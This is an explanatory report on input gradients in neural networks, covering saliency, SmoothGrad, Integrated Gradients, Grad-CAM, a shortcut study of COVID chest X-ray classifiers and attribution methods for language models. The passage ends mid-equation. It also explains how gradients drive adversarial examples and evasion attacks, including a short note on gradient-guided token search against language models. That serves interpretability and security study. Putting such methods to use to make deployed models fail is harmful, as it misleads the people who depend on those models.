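# Input gradients in neural networks: how they explain a model and how they help attack it

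## What an input gradient is and who can compute one

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its input gradient lists, for each input number, the rate at which a chosen output changes when that number alone changes slightly. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values, so the input gradient measures how sensitive the chosen output is to each pixel.

Researchers who want to explain a network's output use input gradients to find the parts of the input to which that output is most sensitive. Attackers use them to find a small change to the input that makes the network fail. The mathematics is the same in both cases, which makes it hard to decide who may compute gradients on a model. The decision depends on how much gradient access helps an investigator, how much it helps an attacker, and whether it is possible to help the investigator without helping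 the attacker.

### Logits and losses

A classifier with $m$ inputs and $k$ categories maps $m$ numbers to $k$ numbers. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, $m$ is 784; a colour picture has three numbers per pixel. The $k$ numbers that come out are the logits: raw scores, one per category, of any size and either sign. A final step called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If $S_c$ is the logit for category $c$, the probability of that category is

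$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}.$$

Language models fit the same description, but their input is text, which can't be changed by small amounts. Text arrives as tokens (words or pieces of words), so the model first looks up a vector of numbers for each token, called its token embedding. Everything after that is ordinary arithmetic, ending in one logit for every token that could come next. Gradients exist with respect to the embeddings, but a small step away from an embedding usually doesn't land on a real token. By contrast, gradient methods apply directly to images, as NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

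A loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is for a given target. The usual loss for a classifier is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the target category. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. In training, the target is the right answer, but an attacker can choose any category as the target.

### From one derivative to a gradient

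Add a small amount $h$ to one input $x_i$, leave the others alone, and see how far the output $f$ moves. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ is that movement divided by $h$, in the limit as $h$ shrinks to zero. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the inputs:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_m}\right).$$

One can use this list to estimate how any small change $r$ to the whole input affects the output, since $f(x+r) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot r$, where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add the products". The sign of an entry shows whether raising that input raises or lowers the output, and its absolute size shows how strongly.

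In a linear model, $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, the gradient is the list of weights $w$, whatever the input. Deep networks are far from linear, so their gradients change from one input to the next, and each gradient describes the network only near its own input. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) computes a gradient for each flower given to a classifier that separates *Iris versicolor* from two related species. One of those species has smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other has larger petals. The gradients for the two species therefore point in opposite directions on petal size, a difference that a single importance score for the whole dataset would have hidden.

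It also matters which output one differentiates. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the logit, on the grounds that the probability of a category can rise merely because the scores of the other categories fall. There is a second reason to care, which shows up in a formula that Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), derived for a network with one hidden layer and one output $g$ between 0 and 1:

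$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_{k} w_k\,\delta_k(1-\delta_k)\,v_{ki}.$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the output of hidden unit $k$, $v_{ki}$ is the weight from input $i$ to that unit, and $w_k$ is the weight from the unit to the output. The sum is the derivative of the logit. The factor in front of it, $g(1-g)$, is 0.25 when $g$ is 0.5 but about 0.01 when $g$ is 0.99. So a very confident network can have a probability gradient close to zero everywhere even when its logit gradient is not.

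### Backpropagation

One way to estimate an input gradient, based on the definition of a derivative, is to run the network once, then run it again for each input with only that input changed slightly. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that takes 150,529 runs. The results are also inaccurate. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains that a large change measures the wrong slope, while rounding error obscures the effect of a tiny one.

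Backpropagation computes every derivative with one forward pass and one backward pass. Baydin and colleagues illustrate the general technique with a function of two inputs, $y = \ln x_1 + x_1x_2 - \sin x_2$, at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$. The forward pass computes and stores $\ln 2 = 0.693$, $2 \times 5 = 10$ and $\sin 5 = -0.959$, then combines them to get $y = 11.652$. The backward pass starts from $y$ and computes how much $y$ changes per unit of change in each of these three values. The rate is 1 for the logarithm and the product, and −1 for the sine because the formula subtracts it.

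The next step back reaches the inputs. The first input, $x_1$, affects $y$ through the logarithm, with slope $1/2$, and through the product, with slope 5, so its derivative is $1/2 + 5 = 5.5$. The second input, $x_2$, affects $y$ through the product, with slope 2, and through the sine, which is subtracted and has slope $\cos 5 \approx 0.284$, so its derivative is about $2 - 0.284 = 1.716$. These two derivatives make up the gradient. A neural network is a much longer chain of additions, multiplications and simple functions with known slopes, so the same method works on it.

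The backward method is useful because it takes little computation. Baydin and colleagues report that computing a gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure, often four to five times. The exact multiple matters less than its upper limit, which does not depend on the number of inputs. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) recounts this result, known as the "cheap gradient principle". Baydin and colleagues timed the methods on a physics formula with 50 variables. The backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the formula once, and nudging took about 29 times as long. The gap would be much larger with 150,000 inputs.

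The backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, so the computer has to either store them, which takes more memory, or compute them again. Each backward pass gives the derivatives of only one output. The full table of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs is called the Jacobian, and computing it for a classifier with 1,000 categories takes 1,000 backward passes. Most uses of input gradients need only one row of this table.

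### Input gradients and parameter gradients

Neural networks learn using backpropagation, but training uses a different gradient, the parameter gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights. Training holds the example fixed and moves the weights a small step against this gradient to reduce the loss, then repeats this for other examples. Using an input gradient means holding the weights fixed and looking at the effect of changing the example.

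The backward pass that computes the parameter gradient can also compute the input gradient, as Baydin and colleagues point out in their description of backpropagation. Anyone who holds a network's weights can therefore compute input gradients with the same software that trained it. Parameter gradients have a separate security problem. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) reconstructed private training images and text from the parameter gradients that participants in joint training exchange. However, in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) found such reconstruction of images improbable in modern systems where the server follows the rules.

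### Explanation and attack

Using input gradients to explain individual decisions goes back to a paper by Baehrens and colleagues, published online in 2009 and in a journal in 2010. They defined the "explanation vector" of an input as the gradient of the classifier's probability at that input, and applied it to fairly small models, including one for drug discovery. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image classifiers. They computed the gradient of one category's logit with respect to the image, took absolute values, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and drew the result as a picture called a saliency map. A saliency map is an attribution (a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output) with one value per pixel.

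The attacks also date from 2013. Biggio and colleagues used gradients to change malicious inputs until a classifier accepted them as harmless, and tested the method on PDF malware detectors. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a deep network misclassify it, and found changes that people could hardly see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples, a term that now covers any input deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong.

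"On purpose" matters in the definition because networks tolerate a lot of accidental damage. In one of Szegedy and colleagues' comparisons on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. The harm comes from the direction of the change, and the gradient supplies a direction.

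An attacker who could replace the whole input would always succeed, so researchers limit the size of the change. This limit is called the perturbation budget and written $\epsilon$ (epsilon). It has to be stated with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the max norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. In its best-known demonstration, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Under the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), altering all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture by 0.007 counts as a change of about 2.7. Neither norm suits every problem. Biggio and colleagues argued that the measure should reflect the attacker's effort, which for a spammer might be the number of words altered.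 In their malware example, the attacker could add content to a file but could not feasibly remove any, and had no need to make the change invisible.

The founding papers on explanation already contained most of an attack. Baehrens and colleagues noted that reversing the sign of their vector gives the changes that would make the opposite category more probable. Simonyan and colleagues gave a second interpretation of their saliency maps, in which large values mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. Both groups wanted to help people understand a model, but Biggio and colleagues did roughly what these observations describe to attack their malware detectors.

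### Levels of access

To compute a gradient exactly, a person needs either the network's weights or someone who will run the backward pass for them. Security researchers sort access to a system into levels, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies these levels to outside auditors of AI models. A query is one input that someone sends to a model to observe its output.

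| Access | What the holder can do | Exact input gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read the outputs | No |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as token probabilities | No |
| De facto white-box | Run any computation on the model, but not copy its weights | Yes |
| White-box | Use the weights, activations and gradients without restriction | Yes |

Definitions of these terms vary more than the table suggests. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a grey-box attacker as one who knows the model and its parameters but lacks the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of auditing, includes the source code and the training procedure in white-box access but typically leaves out the data. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its users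 have white-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, but often only grey-box access under NIST's definition. Because the backward pass requires the weights but not the training data, the definition of Casper and colleagues is more useful for questions about gradients, and this report uses "white-box" in that sense from here on.

Outsiders who cannot see a model's weights cannot compute its exact gradient, but they may still be able to get a useful one from an imitation of the model. Baehrens and colleagues wanted to explain classifiers that output only a category and so have no usable gradient. They fitted a smooth model to the classifier's answers and differentiated that. Biggio and colleagues used a similar approach for an attacker with "limited knowledge", who knows the type of classifier but not its trained weights. This attacker collects similar data, has the target label it where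 possible, trains a substitute on those labels, and follows the substitute's gradient.

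## Gradient explanations of image classifiers

Saliency maps made from the plain gradient are often hard to read and sometimes misleading, so researchers have developed several other methods, each meant to fix a particular fault. The gradient measures local sensitivity, or how much the logit would change if a pixel changed slightly. Some of the later methods instead estimate contribution, or how much of the logit is due to the pixel's current value. A pixel can score high on one measure and low on the other.

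### The plain gradient

If $x_{ijk}$ is the value of colour $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues is

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|.$$

To check whether the bright pixels in such a map are related to the object, Simonyan and colleagues entered a 2013 competition in which programs had to draw boxes around objects. Their network had learned only from category labels. They treated the top 5% of pixels in each map as object and the lowest 30% as background, then used a colour-based program to classify the rest, because the map might mark only the most distinctive part of an object. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from object positions. The maps therefore contain rough information about where the object is.

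How a gradient map is drawn also affects what it shows. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reports that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and that a map can come out almost entirely black unless those gradients are capped. Taking absolute values hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the logit. Smilkov and colleagues still found absolute values clearer for photographs, possibly because the sign depends on the scene. For example, a ball gives negative gradients when it is dark against a bright background and positive ones when it is white against a dark background.

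The more serious fault is saturation. A feature can have a large overall effect on the logit but a derivative near zero, because the logit has already risen as far as that feature can raise it. The plain gradient then gives a low score to a feature the network depends on.

### Gradient times input

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with two investments. Suppose a person invests $x_1 = 100{,}000$ dollars in the first and $x_2 = 1{,}000$ dollars in the second, and their capital in ten years will be $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But multiplying each derivative by the amount invested shows that the first contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars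 and the second only 10,000.

Gradient times input does the same for pixels. The score of input $i$ is

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient × input multiplies the gradient for each input by that input's value and keeps the sign of the result. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which proposed the method, interprets the product as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model, but in a deep network it relies on the gradient at the actual image, which usually changes as the input moves toward zero.

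Ancona and colleagues note that generating adversarial perturbations requires sensitivity, while people usually want an explanation to show contribution. Gradient times input estimates contribution only crudely. A saturated feature still scores zero because its gradient is zero. A black pixel also scores zero if black is stored as 0, so the map for a correctly classified black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball, as Smilkov and colleagues observe. They also warn that multiplying by the picture can copy its edges into the map, making it look sharper for reasons unrelated to the network. The method is still used for comparison, for instance by Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) in *Jacobian Scopes*, a set of attribution methods for language models.

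### Why raw maps look noisy

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background as well as the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle appears because the derivatives fluctuate with tiny changes to the image, although a network might also really rely on scattered pixels. They gradually changed one photograph into a copy with random noise too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every picture along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel they tracked changed substantially.

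*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a unit's slope is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The derivative of such a network is a sum over the routes from input to output along which every unit is on, with each route adding the product of its weights. A change to the input switches some units on and others off, which replaces some of the terms in the sum.

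Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input switches on half the units in a layer and that two different inputs have a quarter of the units on in common. Half of the units that are on for the first input are therefore also on for the second. If every unit on a path through $L$ layers is on for the first input, the probability that they are all on for the second is $1/2^L$. The correlation between the gradients at the two inputs is also $1/2^L$, which is 0.5 for one layer and about 0.001 for ten. When they plotted the derivative of a network with a single input, the curve for one hidden layer looked like a random walk, in which neighbouring values are close together, while the curve for 24 layers looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

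How fast the correlation falls with depth depends heavily on the architecture. Residual networks add each layer's input to its output, which lets the signal bypass the layer. With the usual normalisation, the correlation in a residual network with $L$ layers falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so it is still about 0.1 at 100 layers.

The theorem applies to untrained networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to explain why very deep networks are hard to train, not why saliency maps are speckled, and they expect shattering to decrease during training. Their result makes noisy gradients unsurprising in a deep ReLU network, but it doesn't show how much of the speckle in a trained classifier's map comes from shattering. The moving-photograph experiment is more direct evidence because it used a trained network, although it followed only one pixel of one picture.

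### SmoothGrad

If the gradient fluctuates over distances too small to matter, an average over nearby pictures should be more informative than its value at one point. Smilkov and colleagues compute

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \eta_j),$$

where $M_c$ is the plain gradient map and each $\eta_j$ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. In practice, one makes $n$ copies of the picture, adds different noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues got good results when $\sigma$ was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little further change beyond 50 copies. SmoothGrad therefore needs about 50 backward passes instead of one. It still measures sensitivity, but averaged over a neighbourhood of the picture.

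In a random sample of 200 pictures, Smilkov and colleagues found SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, especially for objects on a uniform background. They judged the maps by eye because nobody has a correct map to compare them with. A map that looks more sensible to a person doesn't necessarily reflect what the network does more accurately. They also say the improvement may have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

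The noise that SmoothGrad adds pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, so the average includes gradients at images that could not exist. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle to these samples and finds such noise in almost every SmoothGrad map, in proportions of up to 12.6%. Averaging over a small neighbourhood also doesn't help with saturation if the logit is flat across the whole neighbourhood.

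### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, approached the problem by first stating conditions that a good attribution should meet. Their method needs a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features in question. One condition, called sensitivity, says that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a score other than zero. (This is a stricter use of the word than "local sensitivity".)

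The plain gradient fails this condition in a very small network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The function equals $x$ when $x$ is below 1 and stays at 1 when $x$ is above 1, so its slope is 1 and then 0. Moving from the baseline 0 to the input $x = 2$ raises the output from 0 to 1. Only $x$ could have caused this rise, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so gradient times input gives $2 \times 0 = 0$. SmoothGrad, with a noise level of 0.4 (20% of the distance from 0 to 2), gives about 0.006, because very few of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1.

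Integrated Gradients collects the gradient along the whole way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average slope along a straight line, and the factor in front is the change in feature $i$ along that line. In the example, the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along is $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is $1/2$, and the score is $(2 - 0) \times 1/2 = 1$.

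A computer approximates the integral with a sum. It generates a series of images that fade from the baseline to the input, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. With five equal steps in the example, it would evaluate the slope at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, get an average of 0.4, and return a score of 0.8. With 25 steps, the score is 0.96.

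The exact scores of all the features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Here that difference is 1, so we can tell that 0.8 is wrong without knowing the right answer. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring it within 5%. Completeness also guarantees the sensitivity condition, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature receives the whole difference in output.

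Completeness fixes the sum of the feature scores but not how it is divided among the features. Gradients collected along a curved path from baseline to input would add up to the same total but could give individual features different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two features that have interchangeable roles and equal values. Later work derived the same method from other sets of conditions, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that each derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

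A reasonable method from outside that class can give a different answer from Integrated Gradients. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, averages over every possible order, and attributes one half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers seems somewhat subjective.

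The disagreement stems from giving each pixel a single score, which cannot record how pixels act together. Ancona and colleagues asked when the scores of a group of features add up to the change in output from removing that group. They proved that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the methods they compared, including gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, can achieve this for groups of every size.

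### The choice of baseline

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline. It scores near zero for most categories, so the attributions roughly add up to the output itself, and it contains no objects. They don't consider a low score sufficient, because someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant", but artefacts of that adversarial picture would appear in the attributions.

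The main objection to a black baseline is that the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates Integrated Gradients into this distance and the accumulated gradients. Because the two are multiplied, a black pixel receives no attribution even when its gradients are large. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for photographs of skin because dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma, and the method would assign no importance to a black lesion. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that an all-black image is unlike anything in most networks' training data, which makes it an odd baseline for a photograph.

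*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists alternatives to a black baseline, including random pixels, a blurred copy of the input and the picture furthest from the input, and finds drawbacks in each. Any single baseline makes the method treat input pixels that match it as unimportant. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) describes Expected Gradients, which is designed to avoid this by averaging over many baselines drawn from a set of real pictures. In a comparison on ordinary photographs, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline failed to highlight black pixels.

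A neutral baseline probably does not exist. In the one-ReLU example, changing the baseline from 0 to 1 changes the score of $x$ from 1 to 0. Both scores are correct, because moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, while moving it from 1 to 2 leaves it unchanged. An attribution measures the change from a particular baseline, so it means little unless the investigator states which baseline was used.

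### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM computes gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its filters tend to respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and its feature maps still record position, which later layers lose.

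If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and each map has $Z$ cells, the method computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Grad-CAM estimates which regions of a picture contain features that count in favour of a category. It runs the picture through the network, then runs the backward pass from the category's logit only as far as the last convolutional layer. Averaging the gradient over each feature map gives that map's weight $\alpha_k$. Grad-CAM then adds up the maps using these weights, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. Because it multiplies gradients by activations, the method is similar to gradient times input, applied to the network's own features.

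Grad-CAM is good at telling categories apart. Given a photograph of a cat and a dog, some of the finer gradient methods produce nearly the same map for both categories, whereas Grad-CAM highlights the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog". Selvaraju and colleagues showed maps to 43 online workers and asked which of two categories each one depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, a modified gradient map, and 61% of the time with that map multiplied by Grad-CAM. When the two methods were used to draw boxes around objects with the same network, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients.

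Grad-CAM maps have low resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so on a picture 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, and small cues are easy to overlook. Setting negative totals to zero also discards evidence against the category. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* applied both kinds of map to a classifier of chest X-rays.

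In the multi-centre comparison, both types of map highlighted medically relevant regions of the lungs, but the finer gradient maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and written annotations.

### A shortcut in chest X-ray classifiers

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used such maps to find out what networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays rely on. Early in the pandemic, several groups had reported high accuracy for such networks. Many had taken their positive and negative examples from different places, so any difference between the sources could serve as a clue to the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way, taking positives from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and negatives from a collection of more than 112,000 from a single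 American hospital. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues drew Expected Gradients maps, using COVID-negative X-rays as the baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the two sources. The maps also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the shoulders.

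DeGrave and colleagues then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray and measuring the change in the network's log odds of COVID-19. The negative X-ray's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive X-ray's fell by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive X-ray's log odds as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's as much. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive X-rays, also raised the predicted odds.

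The maps suggested which features the network might be using, and the swaps showed that it did use them. Testing on data from new hospitals would not have been enough, because some shortcuts also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found differences in patient positioning in both of their datasets, so a network could exploit them and still appear to work in a hospital outside its training data.

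## Gradient methods for interpreting language models

Tokens are discrete, so gradient methods for language models differentiate with respect to the token embeddings. If each embedding has $d$ numbers, the gradient of an output with respect to one token's embedding is a list of $d$ derivatives. In GPT-2 Small, an early open-weight model from OpenAI, $d$ is 768. Investigators usually want one score per token, so each method needs a rule for turning these derivatives into a single number.

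The backward pass goes through every layer of the model before it reaches the embeddings, so it can also give the gradient with respect to the model's internal values. Most recent work on language models uses these internal gradients. They help show which parts of the network produced an answer, while gradients at the embeddings show which words the answer is sensitive to.

### Jacobian Scopes

Let $y$ be the vector that a language model computes at the last position of the prompt, just before the logits. The logits are $Wy$, where $W$ is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. If $x_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ in the prompt, computing the full Jacobian $J_t = \partial y/\partial x_t$ takes $d$ backward passes. Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing one direction $v$ and measuring the effect on $y$ in that direction only:

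$$\mathrm{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t\rVert_2.$$

The vector $v^\top J_t$ is the gradient of the scalar $v\cdot y$ with respect to the embedding of token $t$. One backward pass from $v\cdot y$ gives this gradient for every token in the prompt. A token's score is the length of its gradient.

The choice of $v$ determines which aspect of the prediction the scores explain. Semantic Scope explains the logit of one chosen token by setting $v$ to that token's row of $W$. Its score is the length of the plain logit gradient, which makes it the closest text equivalent of a saliency map. In one example, LLaMA-3.2, a small open-weight model from Meta, predicted whether a person was "liberal" or "conservative". Semantic Scope traced "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South".

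Fisher Scope explains the whole distribution over next tokens, which is useful in translation, where several next words may be acceptable. The KL divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another, is zero at the original prompt and can't be negative, so its gradient there is also zero. Liu and colleagues therefore use its curvature to find the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the distribution most, and take that direction as $v$. On average it accounts for only about 37% of the distribution's total sensitivity to $y$, but using 256 directions instead of one improved their test results only slightly.

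Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence. Lengthening $y$ without changing its direction multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. The method therefore sets $v$ to $y$ divided by its length, to measure how strongly each input token affects that length.

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, one of stories whose last word depends on distant context and one of German–English translations. For each combination of model and dataset, they compared the best of the three Scopes with the better of two established methods, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This slightly favours the Scopes because there were more of them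 to choose from. Fisher Scope or Temperature Scope did significantly better in 10 of the 12 combinations. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients did better in the other, which was translation with Gemma-3 4B.

The margins between the methods were small. For the smallest LLaMA model on the stories, the average fall was 1.32 with Fisher Scope and 1.28 with gradient times input, compared with 0.26 with randomly chosen tokens. It is still surprising that Fisher and Temperature Scope did so well, because the test concerns one particular token and neither method uses the identity of that token.

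Integrated Gradients did badly in several of these tests, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the path it followed from the baseline to the prompt. The path started from zero vectors, so its early steps used inputs unlike any text. On such inputs the gradients are large and concentrate on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are, and they outweigh the more meaningful gradients near the real prompt. Black baselines for images raise a similar concern.

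The influence score also has a direct meaning for an attacker. If $\delta$ is a change to one token's embedding and its length is at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon} v^\top J_t\,\delta = \epsilon\,\lVert v^\top J_t\rVert_2.$$

The score is therefore the most that a small change to the embedding can shift the output, per unit of change. If a token scores 3, changing its embedding by a length of 0.01 can raise $v\cdot y$ by at most about 0.03, and the change that does so points along the gradient. The most influential tokens are also the ones whose embeddings an attacker would gain most by altering. An attacker who can submit only text must still find real tokens that have a similar effect, which requires a gradient-guided search.

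### Attribution patching

In a language model, each token has a vector that passes through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector, and this running total is known as the residual stream.

Activation patching tests what one component of a model does by running the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copying a single activation from one run into the other, and measuring how the output changes. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should end in "Mary". In the second prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer should be "John". The output measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If copying one attention head's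 output from the first run into the second greatly increases this difference, that head carries information about who gave the bag.

Each swap needs its own forward pass, and there can be a huge number to try. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B model.

Attribution patching estimates all the swaps at once. Let $M(a)$ be the output measure as a function of one activation $a$, with the prompt and the rest of the model held fixed, and let $a'$ be the value of that activation on the other prompt. The first-order approximation used earlier for changes to an input applies here too:

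$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a M(a).$$

Two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Each estimate then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. The formula is gradient times input with the second prompt as a baseline.

Attribution patching saves more computation as the number of swaps grows. Testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching needs about as much computation as four forward passes, so Nanda estimates a speedup of 30,000 times. Nanda acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a smarter search would not test every combination.

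### Where the estimate fails

A linear estimate works best for small changes. Nanda found that it worked well for the outputs of individual heads but poorly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP block in GPT-2 Small. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated with true effects for connections between components and found only a weak match ($R^2 = 0.27$). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For one outlying connection, the paper traced the output as the activation moved gradually from one value to the other. The curve was steep at first and then flattened, so a linear estimate from the starting slope was too large.

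Underestimates are a greater problem than overestimates when searching for important components, because an investigator can check an overestimate with one exact swap but will probably never look at a component that scored near zero. Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of underestimates, the first of which is saturation. An attention head uses a softmax to decide how much weight to give each earlier token, and when one weight is close to 1, the softmax is nearly flat. The gradient is then close to zero even if the swap would move the head's attention elsewhere. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them.

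The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.01 instead of 0.10. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results. They recommend using the estimates to decide which components to test first with exact swaps.

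Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the error. Writing $\delta$ for $a' - a$, they split it into

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{a smaller remainder},$$

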